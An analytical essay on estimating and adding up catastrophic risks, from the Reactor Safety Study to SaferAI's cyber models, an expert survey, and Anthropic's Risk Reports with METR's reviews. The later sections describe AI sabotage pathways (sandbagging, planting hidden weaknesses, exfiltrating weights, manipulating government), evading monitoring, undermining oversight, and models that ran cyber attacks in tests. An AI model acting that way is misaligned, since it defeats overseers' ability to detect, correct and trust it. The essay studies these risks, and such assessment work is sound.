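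The study estimated the chance of a core melt, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the chance of a melt at any of them was about 1 in 200 a year. According to Wellock, even Rasmussen was surprised, because experts had long assumed the chance was about 1 in a million.

The sources of the risk were also unexpected. Adding up the sequences showed that most of the risk came from small leaks and "transients", which are events that require the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. These events were less dramatic than large pipe breaks, the accidents that regulators had studied most, but they were frequent enough to contribute about ten times as much risk.

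The team then combined different radioactive releases, weather conditions and nearby populations in 140,000 ways to produce an exceedance curve:

| Early deaths in one accident | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

A very deadly accident would require a core melt, a large release, bad weather and a dense population all at once, so most core melts would kill few people or none in the short term. The study treated the accident, the weather and the population as generally independent, which is plausible because a broken pump, for example, doesn't affect the wind.

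The team found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage, so it left sabotage out of the total. An AI developer would have the same problem with much of its misuse risk, because malicious users choose when to act and look for combinations of weaknesses.

### The criticism and Three Mile Island

The study's summary compared reactors favourably with aeroplanes, fires and meteorites, and critics objected that it concealed how uncertain the estimates were. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the method but could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had greatly understated its margins of error, because the data were inadequate,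 the team could not properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were wrong.

The study gave little credit to operators' ability to improvise, an error that would make its estimate too high, but its treatment of common causes may have made the estimate too low. Lewis and colleagues added that, as with any table of scenarios, nobody could prove the trees complete.

Understating uncertainty can also lower the estimate of average risk. Suppose the estimated chance of a melt is 1 in 20,000, but the true chance is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average is then about 1 in 4,000, five times the original estimate, because the higher value raises the average far more than the lower one reduces it.

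In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of the method, according to the policy statement that one of its lawyers sent to an appeal board that March (Lewis, 1979).

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 with a malfunction that Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, called extremely small and unimportant. A relief valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident, which Kemeny chaired, blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, and found that poor training had left the operators unprepared.

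The sequence combined a transient, a small leak and human error, all of which the study had identified as important. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had warned that the NRC's research and regulation gave these causes too little priority. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, adds that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The focus on large accidents had drawn attention away from smaller ones that were more likely to destroy a reactor.

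The accident is weaker evidence about the study's numbers. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years when the study came out. If that total had doubled by 1979, the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year implied a 2% chance of a core melt by then, and its upper bound of 3 in 10,000 implied about 11%. One accident isn't enough to determine the true rate, but it suggests the estimate was more likely too low than too high.

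Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded the opposite: the estimate was most likely twelve times too high. It agreed, though, that the margins of error were much too narrow. If the estimate was that much too high, the chance of a core melt by 1979 would have been under 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island that year.

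The accident revived the method. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by 1982 the agency's chairman considered the method important for licensing, new reactor designs and deciding what to inspect. The NRC now uses calculated probabilities together with engineering judgement. It opened a later study of reactor risks to much more outside scrutiny, publishing drafts in 1987 and 1989 and substantially changing the analysis in response to the first round of comments.

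## Can AI risks be estimated well enough to be added up?

Adding up risks requires a probability for each one. For the Reactor Safety Study, engineers could at least look up how often pumps and valves had failed. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so assessors depend mainly on test results and expert judgement. Their estimates are useful for comparing risks and for finding the hardest step in an attack, but assessors can't yet add them into a total that a company could reliably compare with a limit.

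*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method. Published attempts range from detailed models of single attacks to a survey covering 24 kinds of risk.

### A cyber attack in numbers

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made one of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

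The team first had to choose its scenarios from 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method. It looked for attacks that were common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI, and chose nine. The attackers range from an amateur, who redirects a company's invoice payments, to a state agency, which steals secrets. In one scenario, a gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a web application, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

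For each scenario, the team calculated

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, such as getting in, gaining higher privileges and moving to other computers. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking tactics. It then used crime statistics, past cases and a security expert's review to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. This baseline is too low for a release decision, which depends on marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the models and tools people already have. The team's risk models instead measure what AI as a whole adds.

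To estimate the effect of AI, the team used scores on two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws). Experts estimated how likely a gang with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at a given step if a particular benchmark task were the hardest the model could solve. They did this for five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. They could revise their answers after discussing them as a group.

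Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combined the experts' ranges into a distribution of the expected loss. Because the factors are multiplied together, as in the earlier formula for misuse, modest increases in several of them can greatly increase the loss.

### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where AI can write convincing personal emails. The estimated losses were much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, so a developer that tested only whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss the effects of more attackers, more attempts and greater damage.

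The best model at the time solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has completed a 32-step simulated break-in, so the higher estimates are probably more accurate now.

The evidence behind these results is thin. The team approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated only the ransomware scenario for small companies. That alone required about 50 estimates from each person in each round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

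For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Errors like these multiply, so if the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% too low, the total would be less than 3% of the correct figure (0.3³). In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was up to ten times the simulated experts' estimate, or more.

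In the two scenarios where AI appeared to reduce the risk, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore come partly from how they estimated uncertainty.

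Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions. They also did not try to calculate total cyber risk, because the scenarios had to be narrow for anyone to estimate them. Even adding up the nine scenarios would be difficult. One covers brokers who steal and sell passwords, and it includes losses from the ransomware attacks that follow. A total that also included a general entry for ransomware would count some attacks twice.

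### Coarse bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues cover a much wider range of risks by asking for less precision. Their framework, which comes with a workbook for assessors, uses bands that can each span a factor of ten. For example, an assessor judges whether the probability of a harm is between 0.1% and 1% or between 1% and 10%, and records the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The framework combines likelihood with severity, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic, and collects the results in a report card.

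Assessors go through a model's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect, and ask what harm could follow from each, alone or in combination. They consider harm from both skill and the lack of it, such as a model being good at hacking or bad at medicine. This should uncover combinations that a list of well-known attacks would miss, though Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

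For misuse, the suggested calculation is

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Coarse probability bands reflect how little assessors know, but multiplying them increases the uncertainty. If one probability is between 10% and 100%, a second between 1% and 10%, and a third between 0.1% and 1%, their product is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The extremes are less likely than the middle if the errors in the three estimates are independent, but an assessor who is too optimistic about one probability may well be too optimistic about all three.

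Adding bands causes a similar problem. If twenty independent risks each have a 0.1% to 1% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is between about 2% and 18%. As with probability bounds, this range is enough for a decision only if the company's limit lies outside it.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, directly asked experts for the probability of harm. They recruited 272 people in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

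The survey covered 24 risk domains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and AI-enabled weapons. For each domain, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or global democratic collapse. Participants rated only the domains they said they knew about, so each domain had between 34 and 163 raters.

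If organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, the average estimated probability of catastrophe was at least 10% in 18 of the 24 domains. With practical, cost-effective measures, it was still above 10% in five domains and at least 5% in all 24. The figures below are for four of the most severe risks.

| Risk domain | Catastrophe within five years, no further measures | With practical measures |
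|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The survey doesn't show that at least one catastrophe is almost certain. If 18 risks each have a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one is 10% if they always happen together, 85% if they are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), and 100% if they overlap as little as possible. Saeri and colleagues note that they did not assess this joint probability and that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

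Even if every expert thought the risks were independent, it would be wrong to calculate 85% from the averages. Suppose half the experts give each of the 18 risks a 1% chance and the other half give each a 19% chance, for an average of 10%. The first group's figures imply a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe and the second group's imply 98%, which average to 57%. An analyst would have to combine the risks separately for each expert before averaging, which is difficult when different people rated different domains.

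The domains also overlap. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Competition between developers causes harm mostly by making other risks worse, for example when a company releases an unsafe model to stay ahead of a rival. Adding the 16.6% for competition to the other figures would therefore count some disasters twice.

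The sample may have raised the estimates. Through the two recruitment channels the researchers could track, 20% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to distinguish 24 technical risks. They report that their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is fairly close for such a difficult question, but the difference between 2% and 20% would matter a great deal in a release decision.

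The survey is more useful for ranking risks and judging where measures might help. Participants estimated that practical measures would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition, but reduce the chance of one from centralised power by only about two-fifths. A bias that raised all the estimates similarly would affect this comparison less than it would affect a total.

### Should experts estimate the whole or the parts?

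SaferAI's method estimates the parts of a risk separately, while the survey asks about the whole risk. Breaking a risk down makes each question easier to answer and shows where experts disagree. If two experts give very different figures for total ransomware losses, we can't tell from the totals whether they disagree about the number of gangs or the strength of companies' defences. Separate estimates also show at which step defenders should strengthen protection. Some experiments from the 1990s, though not about AI, found that people estimate probabilities better when someone breaks the question down for them.

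One advantage of asking an expert directly for the total is that they can consider factors the risk model leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise sharply, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will eventually run out. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed and assume that attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards, so a good expert's guess at the total might be closer to the truth. The expert might also know far more about a new AI model than its scores on two benchmarks.

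Murray and colleagues recognise part of this problem. When experts estimate many narrow steps, each may imagine a different attack, and the combined figure may not describe any attack that could happen. They therefore stop breaking a step down when an expert can judge its result better than the ways of reaching it.

They also acknowledge that their models don't include the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Suppose each gang makes one attempt, and two futures are equally likely. In one, there are 100 gangs and 2% succeed. In the other, there are 300 gangs and 18% succeed. Multiplying the average number of gangs, 200, by the average success rate, 10%, gives 20 successful attacks. The correct average is 28, because the higher success rate comes with the larger number of gangs. SaferAI's simulation corrects for some of this by taking all the values in each run from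 the same expert, so if an expert is pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates are used together. But it treats the uncertainties within a single expert's answers as independent.

Neither of SaferAI's studies tests which method is more accurate. A company could use both, asking one group of experts to estimate the total risk and another to estimate its parts. If the direct estimate were five times the total calculated from the parts, the company should look for what the calculation had left out, or for what had frightened the experts into a high estimate. Averaging the two figures would hide the disagreement.

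### Do long chains make risks look too small?

Multiplying many probabilities can give a tiny result, so critics suspect that estimates built from many steps understate risk. One possible cause is a failure to update the odds of success after each step an attacker passes. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at the first step is 50%. An analyst who used 50% for all five steps would calculate a 3% chance of a successful attack. The true figure is 30%, because most attackers who pass the first step are skilled, which raises the average chance at the second step to 82%.

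Another cause is experts' reluctance to give probabilities close to 100%. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 60% of the time. A cautious expert who says 85% for each step would put the whole attack at about 20%. A chain of steps can also leave out alternative routes, since an attacker who fails to guess a password may find a software flaw.

SaferAI's method partly addresses each of these problems. Experts estimate each step assuming that the attacker has completed the previous one. The team doesn't ask for new estimates of steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, so there are fewer places where caution could lower the result. The model can include several routes for an attacker as alternatives, but the team assigns zero probability to any unlisted route. Models of this kind normally include a small "leak" probability for unlisted causes,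 which Murray and colleagues left out for simplicity.

A long chain can also overstate risk if the analyst leaves out a difficult step, such as moving the stolen money without being caught. The number of steps matters less than whether each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded and whether the list of routes is reasonably complete.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

If assessors overlook one way a scenario could happen, their estimate for that scenario will be too low, but if they overlook the whole scenario, the total will include none of its risk. Jackson and colleagues consider the failures of frontier AI much harder to list than those of a reactor, because AI can do many kinds of work in settings that its developer doesn't control.

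SaferAI's selection favours attacks that have happened before. Murray and colleagues defend this for estimates covering the next 12 months, because entirely new attacks will probably make up a small share of the total in that time. That is reasonable for common crime, where next year's losses will mostly resemble this year's, but less convincing for catastrophes, since most of the feared ones have never happened. A 12-month estimate also doesn't suit a model with downloadable weights, which people may still be using years later.

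New scenarios are also hard to estimate even after someone has thought of them. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and any percentage increase leaves it at zero, so experts have to invent an absolute number.

A systematic search like Wisakanto and colleagues' can reduce the number of missing scenarios, and broad survey questions let experts include dangers they can't describe in detail, but neither method can show that nothing is missing. A company should add an allowance for unlisted scenarios to its total, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, and explain how it chose the size. Leaving out the allowance amounts to assuming that these scenarios add no risk, and an explicit guess, such as 1%, is easier to challenge than that unstated assumption.

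### Are the numbers worse than words?

The survey's average probability of a catastrophe from false information was 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. Since 10% lies inside that range, it isn't clear that false information belongs among the 18 risks at or above 10%. The experts as a group could also be wrong, which the interval doesn't account for. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across the 10% line.

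People usually defend numerical estimates on the grounds that they can be checked. Almost any outcome will fit a prediction of "significantly" more cyber attacks, but if a company predicts ten times the damage and the damage hardly changes, something in its analysis was wrong. Murray and colleagues want to test their method by predicting the results of studies that compare people working with and without AI. They also tested one of their expert reviewers by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities they gave him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one person and three false figures.

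Checking predictions against real attacks is harder. AI models and defences both change within months, so a rise in ransomware might come from a new model, an older one or something else. The rarest risks can't be tested this way, because a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 5%.

Numerical risk estimates are better than verbal ones when a company publishes the whole range and uses it in the decision. If the expected loss is estimated at between $10 million and $100 million and the limit is $50 million, the company should not approve the release just because its best guess is $40 million.

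### What if the analysis itself is wrong?

Very small estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg described in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only if the analysis is correct. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(right) × P(disaster, if right) + P(wrong) × P(disaster, if wrong)

Suppose an analysis concludes that a disaster has a one in a million chance. There is a 1% chance of a serious mistake in the analysis, in which case the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then

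0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million, and ten of those 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. Further safeguards that cut the calculated risk to one in a billion would hardly change the result. For the possibility of a mistake to add no more than one in a million, the chance of a serious mistake would have to be 0.1% or less. Few people could honestly claim such confidence in an analysis of a new AI model. General Electric's estimate for reactor shutdowns shows how badly even experienced engineers can go wrong.

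The 1% and the 1 in 1,000 are themselves guesses, and someone could use such guesses to make any technology look dangerous. They can have some basis in evidence, such as how often reviewers find serious errors in similar analyses. The analysis might also have overstated the risk but, as with the core-melt estimate, an error in that direction changes the average far less. Allowing for a flawed analysis matters much less when the estimated risk is larger. If the estimate were 10%, a 1% chance that the true figure was 50% would raise it only to 10.4%.

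The same mistake can also affect many estimates. SaferAI's risk models all rely on benchmark scores, which may be too low because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI model deliberately performed badly. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other factor if the risk models included it.

Suppose a company estimates that ten independent disasters each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that its tests missed an important ability, in which case each disaster has a 1 in 20 chance instead. Including that possibility raises the chance of at least one disaster from 1% to 3%, and the chance of two or more from about 0.0045% to 0.43%, nearly a hundred times as high. The ten risks have nothing in common except the tests behind the estimates, so a diagram of how the disasters might cause one another would not show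 this connection. A company that wants a useful total should therefore have outsiders test the model by different methods before it spends more time refining the ten separate estimates.

### Harms with no common unit

Even with perfect probabilities, it would be unclear how to add up deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy. SaferAI's cyber study avoids this problem by counting only dollars. That works for invoice fraud, but an attack on a power station can also kill people, and a state that steals military secrets may do damage that can't be measured in dollars.

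Saeri and colleagues' survey puts different harms on one scale. Its threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death if the two are treated as equal. The highest impact band on the British risk register starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which implies £10 million per death, roughly a hundred times as much. Neither scale is meant to set a monetary value on a death, but an analyst who used them that way would reach very different totals from the same estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent and suggest a separate study to reach agreement on them.

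A company can avoid some of these conversions by drawing one exceedance curve for deaths and another for financial losses, each with its own limit. It can then estimate the chance of crossing at least one limit without deciding how many dollars equal a life. For harms that nobody can measure, such as the loss of free elections, the company needs to describe in writing what it would consider unacceptable, and experts can estimate the chance of that happening. The company still has to choose the limits, and people who would suffer different harms may disagree about them. With separate curves, they can at least see how much of each harm the company is prepared to risk.

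## How do AI developers judge overall risk before a release?

The leading AI developers mostly assess a new model for one kind of danger at a time, such as biological weapons or cyber attacks. For each kind, they set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their policy requires stronger safeguards. A developer can keep its existing safeguards unless tests suggest that the model has reached the threshold.

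A developer that uses capability thresholds only has to test what a model can do, which is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But this approach doesn't account for combined risk, so a model just short of four thresholds can be released with the same safeguards as a model far short of all of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets thresholds in four domains:

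| Domain | A model reaches the threshold if |
|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| New chemical and biological weapons | it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | it has enough access, independence and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
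| Automated research | it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress |

Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

Anthropic accounts for one connection between domains. It makes its most demanding recommendations for automated research, partly because faster AI progress could quickly bring on all the other threats. At that level, Anthropic says a developer should be able to show that even its own chief executive could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The policy has no similar rule for a model that comes close to several thresholds without reaching any.

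### What Anthropic requires of itself

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also called for a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company judges the residual risk in each domain (the risk left after safeguards are counted) and the overall risk, and explains in a risk-benefit determination whether the benefits justify the risks. In March, Williams and Freund noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

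Anthropic describes in some detail how it judges the risk in each domain, but for overall risk it commits only to providing a judgement. Its policy doesn't explain how to combine the domains or how much overall risk is acceptable.

In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Williams and Freund point out that the February rewrite removed this promise. They worry that a report that found the risk unacceptable but still justified a release would provoke less of a reaction than a broken promise to pause. On balance they accept the change, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the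 blogger thezvi is more sceptical and reads the new policy as a plan of action, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

Each of Anthropic's Risk Reports covers all the company's models as of a certain date and is not tied to a release. A model released later gets its own risk analysis only if it is significantly more capable than those already analysed. The August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July, so it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out afterwards. Assessing all the models together helps catch risks that accumulate over several modest releases, but the overall judgement may come months after the release it should have informed.

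The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, make the final decision. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, only after approving the report.

### The overall judgement in February

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, rated four threat models:

| Threat model | Anthropic's rating |
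|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | low, with substantial uncertainty |

In a two-sentence overall judgement, Anthropic said it believed that the risks were low for each threat model, with the caveat that the acceleration of AI research was difficult to analyse. Given this, it believed that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

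This judgement covers each risk separately, and whether the total is also low depends on what probabilities the ratings stand for. If "very low" meant a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and "low" meant 1%, the three "very low" risks and one "low" risk would add up to at most 1.3%. If the ratings meant 1% and 5%, the total could be as high as 8%. Adding the risks would also count some harm twice, because sabotage does its damage mainly by making other catastrophes more likely.

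The benefits in the cost-benefit test came from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company. Anthropic argued that this position lets it show that safety measures are practical, advise governments with some credibility and direct AI towards useful work. Its examples included discounts of 70–75% for non-profit organisations and tools for studying how people use AI. Anthropic did not subtract a figure for the risks from a figure for the benefits, and it expected the argument about benefits to matter more if the risks rose.

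If a company weighs the full value of staying at the frontier against the risk of each new model separately, it counts that value many times but each model's risk only once. A company-wide assessment avoids this error, as long as it also adds up the risks of all the models.

Anthropic was more systematic about sabotage, describing eight pathways by which a model's misbehaviour could contribute to a catastrophe. In some, the model quietly does poor work on safety research, or plants hidden weaknesses in code or in the training data of later models. In others, it escapes with a copy of its own weights or manipulates decisions inside a government.

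For each pathway, Anthropic considered how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. Frequency matters because every harmful act is another chance for someone to notice. If each harmful act had an independent 10% chance of being caught by monitoring, a plan requiring 50 of them would escape notice about 0.5% of the time, compared with 90% for a plan requiring only one.

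Anthropic considered the eight pathways representative enough that a strong argument against each would give reasonably high assurance overall. But if each pathway had a 0.5% chance, the total risk could still reach 4%. Anthropic also acknowledged that its findings about training, alignment, safeguards and the model's limited abilities each supported most of the eight arguments, and that a change in any one of these findings could raise the risk substantially.

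### A survey of sixteen employees

The "very low" rating for automated research rested on weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, had done so well on most of the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out dangerous ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed it could.

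METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as one who thought it was zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

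Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. METR saw no reason to think that the company had pressed them strongly, but noted that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result is that 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

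METR's more basic objection to Anthropic's argument was that ruling out full automation of AI research does not rule out the risk. Even if AI can't replace researchers completely, it could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. Progress might then speed up enough to cause the dangers Anthropic was worried about. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields.

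METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a key field of research. This evidence reasonably supports the conclusion in May. But a developer can't have evidence from months of public use before a release, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence when it released the model.

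Anthropic responded only with corrections. METR published a second version of its review that reflected changes it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the employee who had not answered. In that version, METR dropped two of its criticisms but still found the evidence inadequate.

### What changed in August

In its second report, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent security incidents, after three of its models carried out cyber attacks during internal tests. Anthropic added that the evidence could plausibly support a rating of "very low".

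According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, because Anthropic had discovered the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. No threat model was rated above "low". But the February report had already described three "very low" ratings and one "low" as low risks overall, so using the same description again would not show that ratings had risen.

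The argument about misalignment also became more formal. Anthropic divided the expected harm from its models' misalignment into three parts and added them up:

expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that someone caused deliberately

It then divided the first part by the kind of misalignment. For each kind, the expected harm is roughly the chance that the misalignment exists, times the harm it would cause, times the chance that Anthropic fails to stop that harm. Anthropic assessed these factors in words:

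| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist, and how harmful is it? | Would Anthropic stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, in most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

This is closer to the full set of scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick wanted than anything in the British risk register. It even allows for pathways that nobody has listed. Anthropic's main reason for arguing that this part is small is that it searched carefully and covered the possibilities it could think of, but, as with any list of scenarios, that doesn't show how much is missing.

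The factors also depend on one another, because many rely on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight unnoticed. If that claim is wrong, hidden misalignment is more likely to exist and Anthropic is less likely to stop it.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for a flawed analysis shows how much this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that if the claim is right, severe misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and Anthropic has a 20% chance of failing to stop the harm. The product is 0.2%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, in which case the two figures are 15% and 90%. The overall chance of harm is then

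0.95 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0087

or about 0.9%, more than four times the first estimate. Anthropic put the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes at the top of its list of limitations.

The formula covers only misalignment. Anthropic discusses automated research and weapons in separate, less formal sections, so the formula omits the risk that a misaligned model helps someone build a weapon, or that faster research leaves less time to detect misalignment.

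### How much can outsiders check?

In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE.

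METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and other internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed this was in large part because AI was helping with the work. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration overall.

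To judge whether it has crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to research. It defines double the pace as two years of progress in one. If a normal year brought a ninefold improvement in the computing power and efficiency behind a model, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). A doubling within a year therefore does not by itself mean that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

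Anthropic revised this definition on 8 July, a week before the date that the August report covered. Under the revised wording, the company has not crossed the threshold if AI makes research far faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles have grown, so that overall progress stays level or slows. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress in such a case might continue at the same pace. That argument is reasonable as far as runaway progress is concerned, but a company that may revise a threshold shortly before measuring itself against it needs outside reviewers who can examine both the change and the data.

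Once a model crosses the threshold for automated research, Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and leaves out important information. If Anthropic also clearly leads its competitors, it must delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others accelerate too. He promised a further report on Anthropic's pace of progress and where the company stands in relation to its own policy.

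Access has varied widely between reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight because they had only Anthropic's internal report. An outsider who sees only the company's own argument can find gaps in the reasoning but is unlikely to find a fact that the company overlooked, such as a switched-off filter. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both this review and METR's review of the February report, but it removed nothing from either.

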